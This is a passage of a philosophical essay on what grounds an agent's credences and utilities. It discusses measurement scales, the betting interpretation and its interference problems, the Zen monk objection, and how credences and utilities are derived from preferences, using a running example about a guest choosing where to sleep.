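# What makes it true that an agent has a given credence or utility

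## Credences, utilities and what their numbers stand for

Philosophers, economists and statisticians describe people's opinions and desires with numbers. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how confident a person is that something is so, and a utility is a number that represents how much she wants it. Suppose that Mira's credence in life beyond Earth exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that she can sleep in a bed, on a sofa or on the floor tonight, and that she values the bed over the floor. People make claims like these about one another all the time, usually without the numbers. Many of these claims are surely true, but it is much less clear which facts about a person make them true.

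A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition (something true or false that a sentence can express). By convention, 0 means the agent rules the proposition out and 1 means she is certain of it. Credence is finer-grained than belief. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. Calling both attitudes beliefs misses this difference, which a credence of 0.8 in fusion's viability and 0.9999 in the car's stopping would capture.

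A utility is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome, everything considered. It does not measure money or pleasure, though some agents may care about nothing else. Suppose Mira's utilities are 10 for the bed, 6 for the sofa and 0 for the floor. Her host lets her choose between taking the sofa and waiting for the bed, which she will get only if another guest fails to turn up. If he does turn up, she will sleep on the floor. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will result. If Mira's credence that the guest will stay away is 0.5, waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Taking the sofa has an expected utility of 6, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the sofa.

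A preference is a ranking of one option above another, as when Mira ranks the bed above the floor. A disposition is a fact about what she would do, think or feel in given circumstances. Mira may be disposed to pick the bed over the floor even if nobody ever offers her both, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Philosophers dispute whether her preference is that disposition or a mental attitude underlying it. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz treats preferences as dispositions to choose when he explains how to measure utility. But Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, thinks a choice is at best defeasible evidence of a preference.

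### Grounding, elicitation and rationality

The question of what makes it true that Mira's credence exceeds 0.5 is a question about grounding, that is, about which other facts this one holds in virtue of. It differs from the question of how anyone could find out her credence. Procedures for finding out, such as offering her bets or asking her, are called elicitation. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is good evidence of how warm a room is, but the warmth does not consist in that height, and the room would be just as warm without the thermometer. Mira's answer to a survey might likewise be evidence of her credence without being what her credence consists in. Some philosophers have thought that her credence consists in her readiness to bet, which is a substantive claim that needs an argument. If they are right, the procedure of offering her bets and the ground of her credence nearly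 coincide.

Elliott also cautions that explaining why numbers suit a quantity is different from saying what the quantity depends on. Physicists can assign numbers to mass, velocity and momentum together, using the way mass and velocity jointly determine momentum, but nobody concludes from this that mass depends on momentum. So if a mathematician shows how to derive a set of credences and utilities from Mira's preferences, this does not yet establish that the preferences ground them.

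The credence Mira ought to have is also distinct from the credence she has. Her evidence might support a credence of 0.2 in alien life while her actual credence is 0.7. Bradley complains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that decision theorists have seldom distinguished the problem of justifying their claims about rational belief and desire from the problem of measuring belief and desire. The two problems are related, though. Schwarz says it is hard to tell whether believing something to degree 7 would be irrational until we have some idea of what believing something to that degree would be.

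### No number in the head

A common objection to credences is that people do not have numbers in their heads. Titelbaum compares this to refusing to measure the temperature of a gas because its molecules have no numbers attached to them. Schwarz makes the same point with a chunk of iron that has a mass of 2 kilograms. There is no 2 in the iron, and its mass is 2000 in grams or 4.40925 in pounds. But the mass itself is objective, and would be the same if there were no people. The numbers are useful because an object's mass affects how it behaves, including how hard it is to lift and which way it tips a balance.

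Although this complaint fails, a related demand is harder to meet. Schwarz argues that if Mira's credence in some proposition is 1/2, more basic facts about her must ground this, and those facts cannot involve the number 1/2. Otherwise nothing explains why 1/2 is the right number for her state rather than 3/4. Even if the credence is a real inner state that causes her behaviour, we still have to explain why that state gets that number. The same goes for a utility of 10 for the bed.

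### Order, intervals and ratios

Numbers can represent non-numerical things when relations among the numbers match relations among the things. How much of the arithmetic also applies to the things varies from case to case. In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

An ordinal scale represents only order. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Measurement in Science* explains that equal gaps between its numbers have no empirical significance. Any other ten numbers in increasing order would represent the same ranking.

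Celsius is an interval scale. Two of its points are fixed by convention, 0 for the freezing of water and 100 for its boiling, and these determine the number for every other temperature. To change the zero and the unit, we multiply every reading by a positive number and add a constant. For example, we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Elliott illustrates what this changes and what it preserves with the hottest temperatures on record in Australia, 50.7 °C, and Antarctica, 19.8 °C. The Australian figure is more than double the Antarctic one in Celsius but less than double in Fahrenheit, where the two are about 123 and 68. Whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another therefore depends on the scale. Comparisons of differences, however, are the same on both scales, so the Australian record is just over halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water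 on each.

Length is measured on a ratio scale. Zero means no length, so only the unit is open to choice, and an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches or light years. Elliott finds a further convention in how we represent joining two rods end to end. We add their numbers, but we could multiply them instead. If a multiplicative scale assigns 2 to one metre, it assigns 4 to two metres and 16 to four metres, so doubling a rod's length squares its number. This scale also represents lengths consistently. We can therefore tell which features of the numbers are meaningful only after we settle which operation on numbers represents which relation among the things measured.

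The choice between these scales matters for utility. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, whom Schwarz calls ordinalists, held that utility has only an order. If Mira picks the bed over the sofa and the sofa over the floor, any three numbers in descending order can represent her utilities. The order is enough to support the claim that she values the bed over the floor, but not to compare expected utilities. If the bed stays at 10 and the floor at 0, but the sofa drops from 6 to 4, the order is unchanged, yet waiting for the bed, with its expected utility of 5, now beats the sofa. So if utility were only an order, which act has the greater expected utility would often depend on somebody's arbitrary choice of numbers.

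An interval scale avoids this problem. If we convert Mira's original utilities as we would convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, they become 50 for the bed, 42.8 for the sofa and 32 for the floor. Waiting now has an expected utility of 41, and the sofa is still the better choice. The conversion preserves how the differences compare, so the step from floor to sofa is still one and a half times the step from sofa to bed. Expected utility needs that comparison but, as Schwarz notes, does not need ratios of the utilities themselves. It therefore means nothing that the floor had a utility of 0, or that another outcome might have twice the utility of the sofa.

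### What "above 0.5" means

Some of the meaning of 0.5 is also conventional. Schwarz points out that we might have measured credence from 0 to 100, or from −100 to +100, and Mira's threshold would then have been 50, or 0. Each of these numbers marks the point halfway between ruling a proposition out and being certain of it. Finding the halfway point for temperature requires a thermometer, but we can find it another way for credence, because every proposition has a negation.

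Write c(A) for Mira's credence that there is alien life and c(not-A) for her credence that there is none. Make two assumptions. One is additivity: when two propositions cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of her credences in each. The other is that certainty has the value 1, and that Mira is certain that there either is alien life or isn't. It follows that

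c(A) + c(not-A) = c(A or not-A) = 1.

Since c(A) and c(not-A) sum to 1, if c(A) is above 0.5, then c(not-A) is below 0.5, so Mira is more confident in A. Conversely, if c(A) is greater than c(not-A), it is more than half of their sum, so it is above 0.5. Given the two assumptions, saying that her credence in alien life exceeds 0.5 means exactly that she is more confident in alien life than in its absence. The second description contains no number, so it is the kind of fact that could explain why the number is right.

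Giving certainty the number 1 rather than 100 is pure convention, but additivity looks like a real claim about Mira. Without it, one of the two descriptions can be true of her while the other is false. Suppose her credence is 0.6 that there is alien life and 0.7 that there is none. Her credence in alien life is above 0.5, yet she is more confident that there is none. If her credences are instead 0.4 and 0.3, she is more confident that there is alien life, but her credence in it is below 0.5. This can happen even with additivity if Mira is somehow less than certain that there either is alien life or isn't. If her credence in that is 0.9, split into 0.48 for alien life and 0.42 against, she is more confident in alien life with a credence below 0.5. When people say in ordinary speech that Mira thinks alien life "more likely than not", they seem to mean that she is more confident that it exists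 than that it doesn't, rather than that her credence is above 0.5.

Could Mira have a credence of 0.6 in alien life and 0.7 in its absence? Schwarz allows that we seem able to imagine agents whose credences do not add up, but insists that we then owe an account of what we are imagining. Comparing alien life with its absence cannot be what makes 0.6 the right number, because Mira is more confident in its absence, which would suggest a credence in alien life below 0.5. A comparison with a coin that she regards as fair might do so instead. She might be more confident in alien life than in heads, and also more confident in its absence than in heads. This state of mind would be odd, but we can describe it, and it would give some sense to placing both credences above 0.5.

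Claims about 0.5 also require less than claims about other numbers. If Mira is more confident that there is alien life than that there is none, it follows only that her credence in alien life is between 1/2 and 1. Elliott uses a pair of gambles to show why that is often too little to determine what she should choose. One ticket pays $1 if there is alien life, the other pays $2 if there is none, and each extra dollar matters equally to Mira. The first ticket has the higher expected utility only if her credence in alien life is above 2/3. At 0.6 she should take the second ticket, because its expected utility is 0.8 and the first ticket's is 0.6. At 0.7 she should take the first, because its expected utility is 0.7 and the second ticket's is 0.6. In both cases she is more confident that there is alien life than that there is none. The order of her credences alone doesn't determine which of them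 are above 0.5 either, since squaring every credence would keep the order but turn 0.6 into 0.36.

An account of what grounds credences and utilities must therefore explain the order of Mira's confidence in different propositions and of her preferences among outcomes. For credence, it must also explain the midpoint, through the negation or in some other way. For utility, it must also explain how differences compare. If we put the bed at 1 and the floor at 0, something about Mira has to make 0.6 right for the sofa and 0.2 wrong, although both numbers fit the order of her preferences. Elliott would also like the account to work in fundamentally the same way for ideally rational agents and for people who make logical mistakes, which presumably includes Mira.

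There are five main answers. The most behavioural is that Mira's credences and utilities consist in her dispositions to choose, such as how much she would pay for a bet on alien life. Constructivists regard credences and utilities as only a way of representing the whole pattern of her preferences. Interpretivists hold that her credences and utilities are whatever the best overall interpretation of her assigns. Comparativists reduce her credences to facts about which propositions she is more confident in than others, and Konek examines three ways of explicating credence through such comparisons. Realists take credences and utilities to be psychological states that help cause her preferences and do not reduce to them.

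## The view that credences and values are dispositions to choose

The simplest and most behavioural answer is that credences and values are dispositions to choose. On this view, Mira values the bed over the floor because she would take the bed if she could have either, and her credence in alien life exceeds 0.5 because of the bets on alien life she would accept. Both claims can be true even if she has no feeling of any particular strength and no inner quantity of desire.

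This answer is attractive mainly because other people can check what Mira does. Usually our only reason to credit someone with a desire is that it would explain her behaviour, and this is even clearer for the strength of desires. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz gives the example of getting out of bed because his sense of duty is stronger than his desire to stay there. If somebody said that his desire to stay was stronger even though he got up, we would not understand the claim without further explanation.

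If credence is a disposition to choose, its link with action needs no explanation. Feelings look like a poor substitute for such dispositions. Suppose credence were a sensation of conviction that Mira has when she thinks about alien life. Schwarz finds it hard to see why a rational person's choices should follow the sensation's intensity, or why the sensation should respond to evidence. It is also unclear why rationality would require everyone to feel it at full intensity when they think of a logical truth.

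Dispositions might also explain why credences have numerical values without assuming that people have numbers in their heads. We can stipulate that an object has a mass of n kilograms if and only if it balances n copies of a standard kilogram. Perhaps we can use choices to assign numbers to credences in a similar way. Mira would regard some offer as neither good nor bad, and the terms of that offer would determine the number for her credence.

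### Revealed preference

Economists call the view revealed preference theory when they apply it to values. On this theory, an agent's preferences are patterns in what she chooses or would choose. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) associates this conception of preference with the economist Paul Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's rough definition was that a person prefers one act to another if she would choose it when she had to choose between just those two. The "would" matters because if preferences required actual choices, Mira would have no preference between most pairs of things.

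Suppose Mira wrongly believes that the bed is full of bedbugs, so she lies down on the floor. If her values consist in her choices, she values the floor over the bed. That seems false, because she would love a clean bed. Another guest might think the bed is clean but choose the floor because he likes hard surfaces. Both guests make the same choice, so we cannot tell what either values until we know what each believes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has pressed this objection against economists who equate preference with choice. In Schwarz's version, someone picks an apple over a banana that she wrongly thinks is made of wax.

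Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference theory, thinks the theory can accommodate this. Economists may use an agent's beliefs to describe her options, and still treat her preference between those options as a matter of how she chooses. Mira believes she is choosing between an infested bed and a bare floor, and her choice correctly reveals that she prefers the floor. Whether she prefers a clean bed to the floor depends on what she would choose if she believed the bed was clean.

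This seems a good reply for economists, who can leave it to others to say what a belief is. It helps less with what makes claims about Mira true, because the account now explains her values partly by her beliefs. If we then explain her beliefs by her choices, the explanation is circular, because those choices also depend on her values. One way to avoid the circle is to assume that the agent wants a particular thing, such as money, and infer her beliefs from her bets. Another is Frank Ramsey's method, which derives beliefs and values together from a larger set of preferences.

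Mira's choices can mislead us about her preferences even when her beliefs are accurate. If she considers two beds equally good, she will still choose one, and her choice will look like a preference for it. She also has preferences about things that no one can offer her. Schwarz considers someone who desires both peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. If this person faced a choice between the two, his beliefs about the world would have to be very different from his present ones, so his choice might not match how he ranks the two now. Schwarz concludes that "preference" has at least two senses. It can refer to what someone would choose if she faced a choice, or to how she ranks the options given her present beliefs and desires.

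### The betting interpretation

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective school of probability, wanted to tie the notion of probability to experiments that somebody could at least conceivably carry out. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, traces this ambition to early twentieth-century physics. The experiment in this case is a bet. Offer Mira a ticket that pays $1 if there is alien life and nothing otherwise. If her credence in alien life is c, the ticket's expected payoff in dollars is

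c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c.

So if Mira values money in proportion to its amount, she should pay at most c dollars for the ticket. The betting interpretation instead derives her credence from the price. If 60 cents is both the most Mira would pay for the ticket and the least she would sell one for, her credence is 0.6, and having that credence consists in having this fair price.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson's *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (2014) gives a more general definition. A bet is fair for an agent if she is willing to take either side of it. If all the bets on a proposition that are fair for her have the same ratio of price to prize, that ratio is her betting rate, and the betting interpretation identifies her credence with it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson think the interpretation is more plausible if it appeals to her dispositions to bet rather than to the bets she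 actually makes.

On this interpretation, "above 0.5" has a definite meaning, namely that Mira would pay more than half the prize. We can also make sense of her having the odd combination of a 0.6 credence in alien life and a 0.7 credence in its absence. She would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket on alien life and up to 70 cents for a ticket on its absence. If she buys both at those prices, she spends $1.30 and gets back exactly $1, so she is certain to lose 30 cents. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.3, she would sell both tickets for 70 cents in total, pay out $1, and again lose 30 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many have used Dutch books to argue that rational credences are additive. Schwarz points out that a risk of losing money is not in itself a fault in someone's beliefs. An eccentric might, after all, reward people whose credences fail to add up.

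### Why the price is not the credence

The step from price to credence assumed that Mira values money in proportion to its amount, and hardly anyone does. Suppose she has $100, and her utility for money is the square root of her wealth. Her credence in alien life is 0.55, and the ticket now pays $100. If she buys it for x dollars, she will have 200 − x dollars if there is alien life and 100 − x dollars if there isn't. Keeping her money has a utility of √100 = 10, so the most she will pay is the x for which

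0.55 × √(200 − x) + 0.45 × √(100 − x) = 10.

The solution is about 48.5. Mira will not pay half the prize, although her credence is above 0.5. She would pay $50 only if her credence were at least about 0.57.

If she instead sells the ticket for y dollars, she will have y dollars if there is alien life and 100 + y dollars if there isn't, and her expected utility stays at 10 when y is about 60.9. So she would buy the ticket for $48.50 or less and sell it for $60.90 or more, but she would not do both at any price. By Rabinowicz and Eriksson's definition, no bet of this size is fair for her. We would put her credence below 0.5 if we went by her buying price and above 0.6 if we went by her selling price.

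Smaller stakes reduce the distortion. If the ticket pays only $1, Mira will buy it for up to about 54.9 cents, which is very close to her credence. But she may not think carefully about a bet with so little at stake. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti worried about both the relation between money and utility and how much people care about their bets.

People also have attitudes to betting itself. Ramsey noted in 1926 that someone may be eager or reluctant to bet because she enjoys or dislikes excitement. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found in a series of experiments that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on an equally probable chance event, and paid a significant premium to do so. If Mira prides herself on her astronomy, she may pay more for a ticket on alien life than for a lottery ticket,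 even though her credence that each will win is the same.

A dispositionalist who cares only about the threshold of 0.5 does not need prices. Suppose Mira has a free choice between a ticket that pays $100 if there is alien life and a ticket that pays $100 if there is none. As long as she wants the money, and wants it equally in either case, she will take the ticket on whichever proposition she is more confident in, whatever the shape of her utility function. Peter Walley, whom Elliott quotes, explains greater and lesser degrees of belief in nearly these terms, though he allows that there may be more to belief than such dispositions. Mira's credence in alien life is 0.55, so she takes the ticket on alien life. Given additivity, her choice puts her credence on the correct side of 0.5, which her buying price did not. This seems to be the best account of the threshold that a dispositionalist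 can give.

Even this method has trouble measuring Mira's credence in alien life, because probably nobody will ever establish that there is none. Astronomers might find life on another planet, but they cannot search every planet in the universe. The ticket that pays if there is no alien life will almost certainly never pay, so Mira has reason to take the ticket on alien life even if her credence in it is only 0.2. The price she would pay for a ticket can misrepresent her credence for the same reason. Suppose her credence in alien life is 0.6, but her credence that anyone will find it in her lifetime is 0.1. If she cares only about money she can collect, she should pay no more than about 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when somebody finds alien life.

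De Finetti responded by restricting the theory. According to Berkovitz, he assigned probabilities only to verifiable events. This seems to leave Mira without a credence that there is no life beyond Earth, although she appears able to doubt it. A dispositionalist might instead ask what she would pay if an infallible judge were going to settle the matter tomorrow. But Mira would then have to believe in the judge, and that belief may change her opinion about life beyond Earth.

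### When the offer changes the answer

Suppose Mira's credence in alien life is 0.6, and an astronomer offers to sell her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if there is alien life. According to the betting interpretation, she should be willing to buy it. But she thinks he is four times as likely to make this offer if there is no alien life as if there is. Her odds on alien life were 3 to 2, and his offer changes them to 3 to 8, a credence of about 0.27, so she should now pay no more than about 27 cents. If he had offered to buy a ticket from her instead, she might have suspected that he had detected something, become more confident in alien life and refused to sell for 60 cents.

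Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the problem of interference. Ramsey had already noticed it, and compared the bet to an electric charge that a physicist introduces to measure electric intensity, thereby changing the distribution she wanted to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson trace the problem to a mistake about which credence guides a bet. Whether Mira should bet on a proposition A depends on how confident she is that A would be true if she made the bet, on the supposition that she has the opportunity to make it. They write this credence as

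P(bet on A □→ A | opportunity to bet on A),

where the arrow means "if she were to do this, that would be so" and the vertical line means "given". As Eriksson and Rabinowicz note in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), it coincides with her credence in A if the opportunity to bet is no evidence about A and she does not expect the bet to affect whether A is true.

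Bets can also interfere by affecting the outcome, not only by providing evidence as the astronomer's offer does. Mira may be confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but if she had money on it, trying to fall asleep might keep her awake. A bet that she will stay awake would give her a reason to drink coffee. Schwarz is quite confident that he will buy no bets today. Given his present beliefs, a bet that pays £1 if he buys none has an expected payoff close to £1. Yet it would be irrational for him to buy it even for 10p, because buying it would make him lose.

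Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb do not think cases like the astronomer's threaten the betting interpretation. Once his offer has lowered Mira's credence to 0.27, she will bet at a rate of 0.27, so her credence and betting rate still match at the time of the bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that when we offer a bet to find out someone's credence, we want to know the credence she had before we made the offer.

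In other cases the offer doesn't change the agent's credence, but she still won't bet at the rate that matches it. Bradley and Leitgeb imagine a bet on a fair coin in which somebody will secretly swap all the money for counterfeit notes if the coin lands heads. A person who knows this has a credence of 1/2 in heads, but she won't bet on heads at even odds, because she can lose real money and win only fake money. Rabinowicz and Eriksson give a more realistic example. Suppose the astronomer asks Mira to commit to a bet at 60 cents, and will tell her only afterwards whether she is buying or selling. His offer isn't evidence for either answer, so her credence stays at 0.6. But she suspects that he knows more than she does and will pick the side on which she loses, so she declines.

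Whether some alleged cases of interference are real depends on which decision theory is correct. Suppose Mira is confident that she is not a gambler, and someone offers her a bet that she is not. If she accepts, her acceptance is some evidence that she is a gambler. Evidential decision theorists, who evaluate an act partly by what it is evidence for, think she should take this into account. Causal decision theorists think she should consider only what the act would bring about, and a single bet will not turn her into a gambler. Rabinowicz and Eriksson concede that this example works only if evidential decision theory is correct. The astronomer's offer is a problem on either theory, since Mira learns of it before she chooses.

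A defender of the betting interpretation can reply that dispositions often do not manifest. A glass in protective packing is still fragile, although it would not break if dropped. Philosophers say the packing masks its fragility. They call a disposition finkish if the circumstances that should trigger it would remove it instead. Charles Martin, who introduced the idea, described a wire that is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. A breaker in the circuit would open at the first touch, so the wire would not conduct. Perhaps Mira's disposition to pay 60 cents is finkish too, and she loses it when the astronomer makes his offer. When he won't reveal which side he will take, she might keep the disposition while his offer masks it.

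Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive, but they are suspicious of dispositions that are so systematically interfered with. We can accept an occasional wire with a circuit-breaker, but if testing for a disposition regularly prevents it from showing itself, we may start to doubt that it exists. They also consider Sebastian Enqvist's suggestion that we look at the bets an exact double of the agent, living in another possible world, would make about events in the actual one. The double's bet cannot keep Mira awake, but an offer could still give the double new evidence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson mainly object that we know which hypothetical bets to construct only because we already understand what the agent's degrees of belief are. The same objection applies to masks and finks. To say what Mira would pay without any interference, we have to imagine an offer that leaves her credence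 as it was, so we already mention the credence we wanted to explain.

### Betting on one's own choices

The betting interpretation has particular difficulty with acts an agent is still deliberating about. Mira can take the sofa, with a utility of 6, or wait for the bed, with an expected utility of 5. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her, and someone offers her a bet that she will wait. If the price is $2 and the prize is $4, she can buy the bet, wait, and be sure of gaining $2. Waiting is then worth 5 + 2 = 7, more than the sofa, so she accepts. If the price is 50 cents and the prize is $1, waiting is worth only 5.5, so she declines the bet and takes the sofa. The price is half the prize in both cases, but her decision depends on how much she stands to gain, so she has no betting rate for the proposition that she will wait.

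Wolfgang Spohn gave an argument of this form in 1977, and held that people have no credences about acts that are under their control. Philosophers refer to this as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. If it is true, Mira must lack other credences as well. Suppose her credence that she will sleep well is 0.7. Suppose also that it is 0.9 on the assumption that she takes the sofa and 0.4 on the assumption that she waits. If her credences obey the laws of probability and q is her credence that she will take the sofa, then

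0.7 = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q),

so q = 0.6. Anyone who denies that Mira has a credence about taking the sofa must therefore deny that she has all these credences about sleeping well. Spohn accepted this kind of consequence, as Elliott (2017) reports in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that Spohn's argument proves too much. If the gain is large enough, a bet on what Mira will do next month also gives her a reason to do it, so she has no betting rate for that act either. But she surely has opinions about whether she will do it. A defender of the betting interpretation could imagine that she will forget the bet by then. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the more outlandish such idealisations are, the harder it is to believe that the betting interpretation explains what credences are.

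Spohn had another argument, which does not assume that credences are betting rates. He thought that credences about one's own options play no role in rational decision-making, so there is no theoretical reason to posit them. Elliott replies that a credence can exist without playing this role. In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences about matters beyond her control play no role in her decisions either, yet people do have such preferences. Elliott knows from experience that he tends to choose caffeinated drinks, and he thinks he can be confident that he will do so again even while he is making up his mind. He adds that Spohn's thesis has the strange implication that his credence would disappear for the brief moment of choice, though he has it the day before and will have it again afterwards. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising credences in response to evidence, does not allow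 credences to disappear and come back.

There may still be some truth in the thesis. Elliott is more open to Rabinowicz's suggestion that people have credences about their options while they deliberate but cannot access them then. Elliott suggests that perhaps they merely ought not to use them. On either suggestion, Mira can have a credence that she will wait without having a betting rate for it. That seems the more natural conclusion to draw from the bets on waiting for the bed. Her lack of a betting rate shows that she lacks a credence only if credences are betting rates, which is the claim in dispute.

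### The Zen monk

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that an agent could have credences without having any preferences. They imagine a Zen Buddhist monk who believes that Mount Everest, and not K2, stands across the valley from him, but who is indifferent among all things, and therefore among all bets. They conclude that if such a monk is conceivable, no account that conceptually ties credences to preferences can be correct. They themselves treat credence as a primitive notion.

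A formula that Elliott uses to explain the betting interpretation makes it clear what goes wrong. Let U stand for an agent's utilities and P(A) for her credence in A. For a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise,

P(A) = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

For example, if an agent's credence in A is 2/3, the ticket's utility is two-thirds of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of a dollar. The formula already corrects for how she values money. But everything has the same utility for the monk, so the formula gives 0/0 whether his credence in A is 0.1 or 0.9.

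Elliott is inclined to think that a monk this indifferent is conceivable, though one might object that even a monk would rather avoid a kick in the shins. He also argues that agents who do have preferences can raise the same problem, because their preferences may fit more than one set of credences. He grants that the monk refutes the view that credences are nothing more than the preferences an agent has at the time. But he doubts that many people ever held this view, and thinks an account of credence can also appeal to the preferences an agent would have under other conditions.

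He asks us to imagine two such monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences. Giving them new information will not reveal the difference, since they will remain indifferent whatever they learn. Elliott proposes holding their beliefs fixed and varying their desires. Suppose Zee's credence in alien life is 0.7 and Zed's is 0.3. If they both came to want money but kept their beliefs, Zee would choose a ticket on alien life over a ticket on its absence, and Zed would do the opposite.

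But how can we hold the monks' beliefs fixed without already knowing what makes them the beliefs they are? Elliott answers by imagining a robot, Robo, built to follow some decision theory, with one compartment in his head for beliefs and another for desires. Investigators can observe each compartment's state but do not yet know which beliefs or desires it stands for. They work out which preferences Robo would have if the belief compartment stayed in one state while the desire compartment went through all of its states. Two belief states may produce the same preferences given some desires, but Elliott argues that if the decision theory resembles expected utility theory, any two different sets of credences will produce different preferences given suitable desires. The investigators can therefore work out what Robo believes by comparing the whole pattern of preferences with what the decision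 theory predicts for each set of credences. The procedure is not circular, because they identify the belief compartment's state by looking at it.

This seems a good defence of a close connection between credences and preferences, but a much weaker defence of the idea that a credence consists in what an agent, as she now is, would choose. Zee and Zed differ in an inner state that would guide their choices if they came to want something. Even if we call this a more remote disposition to choose, we still need to refer to a state that stays the same, to exclude the possibility that the change that gave the monks a desire for money also changed their opinions about aliens. Elliott doesn't object to such states. He expects a plausible account to be broadly functionalist, characterising credences by the roles they play, including what they typically cause.

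### Measuring credence without defining it

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey thought that bets can measure credence even though they do not define it. As Rabinowicz and Eriksson explain, this makes the counterexamples less damaging. Bets, like thermometers, can be reliable within a certain range even if they fail outside it. If Mira hates gambling and refuses every bet, the betting interpretation implies that she has no credence in alien life. Jeffrey could say that she has one but that betting is the wrong way to measure it.

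Ramsey probably held a similar view. He thought betting was a fundamentally sound way to measure belief, but not general enough and bound to be inexact. Rabinowicz and Eriksson think de Finetti wavered between defining credence by bets and measuring it with them. Berkovitz goes further and argues that de Finetti used "operational definition" to mean only a definition that provides a way to measure the thing defined. De Finetti said that we cannot observe a person's opinions directly but can test them through her decisions. He also worried that someone who faces a bookie may have reasons to hide her real probabilities. That worry would make no sense if her probabilities were, by definition, the rates at which she bets.

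Rabinowicz and Eriksson think the comparison with thermometers is too generous. We can say over which temperatures a thermometer works, but there is no particular range of propositions for which bets are reliable, since an offer could be evidence about anything. Jeffrey might do better to specify a range of circumstances instead. Bets should measure Mira's credence fairly well if the offer gives her no evidence about the proposition, the bet has no effect on the outcome, somebody will eventually settle the bet, and the stakes are small but still matter to her. A machine that offered bets on randomly chosen propositions, and picked her side by tossing a coin, might come close to meeting these conditions. But to check that the machine's offer gives Mira no evidence about alien life, we have to ask whether it would change her credence. This question makes sense only if she already has a credence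 distinct from her response to the offer.

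## Deriving credences and utilities together from preferences

We can infer Mira's credences from her choices only if we already know her utilities, and vice versa. Suppose she gives up the sofa to wait for the bed, knowing that she will sleep on the floor if the other guest turns up. She may dislike the sofa, or she may be confident that he won't turn up. If we set the utility of the floor at 0 and the bed at 1, the expected utility of waiting equals her credence that he will stay away. We can conclude from her choice only that this credence is at least as high as the sofa's utility. The credence and the utility could be 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.9 and 0.8. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, decision theorists call this the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire.

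A large enough set of Mira's preferences might determine both her credences and her utilities, although no single preference determines either. Similarly, an equation with two unknowns has many solutions, but several such equations together may have only one.

### Lotteries with known chances

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known method in 1944. It removes one of the unknowns, the agent's credences, by using lotteries whose chances she knows. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the method assumes that her credence in each result matches its chance, and that she maximises expected utility. Mira might have to choose between the sofa and a lottery that gives her the bed with chance x and otherwise the floor. With the bed's utility set at 1 and the floor's at 0, the lottery's expected utility is x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x. If she is indifferent when x is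 0.6, the sofa's utility is 0.6.

The method also works for outcomes better than the bed or worse than the floor. Suppose Mira is indifferent between the bed and an even chance of a hotel room or the floor. Then half the hotel room's utility equals 1, so its utility is 2. If she is indifferent between the floor and a lottery that gives her the bed with chance 0.2 and a night on the porch with chance 0.8, then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × U(porch) = 0, so the porch has a utility of −0.25.

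The method assumes that Mira maximises expected utility, even though we are still trying to find her utilities. Schwarz defends this as applying the principle backwards, to infer utilities from preferences. To measure anything we cannot observe directly, we have to assume something about how it relates to things we can observe. The assumption could be false of Mira. If she preferred the sofa to every lottery between the bed and the floor, however likely the bed, no lottery would tie with the sofa, and the method could not assign it a utility.

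Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified five conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the method to work. For any two options, Mira must prefer one or be indifferent (completeness), and her preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). Since she ranks the sofa between the bed and the floor, some lottery between the bed and the floor must be better than the sofa and another must be worse (continuity). Since she likes the bed at least as much as the sofa, replacing the sofa with the bed as a prize must never make a lottery worse (independence). Finally, she must care only about the overall chance of each outcome, not how many stages a lottery has (reduction). They proved that an agent's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, and that any two such functions differ at most in their zero and unit.

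This answers the ordinalists, at least for agents who meet the conditions. Mira's indifference between the sofa and a particular lottery makes 0.6 rather than 0.2 the right number for the sofa. But the method assumes that her credences match the chances, and doesn't explain what those credences consist in. Nor can the assumption be applied to questions such as whether there is alien life, because no one knows the chance of it.

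### Ramsey's method

In 1926, Ramsey had already found a way to do without known chances. He used gambles of the form "this outcome if a proposition is true, that outcome if it is false". He first needed a proposition in which the agent's credence is exactly 0.5, and he had to identify it from her preferences alone.

Let N be some proposition that Mira does not care about. Schwarz suggests that the number of stars is even. Suppose she is indifferent between "bed if N, floor if not" and the reverse, "floor if N, bed if not". If she maximises expected utility, then

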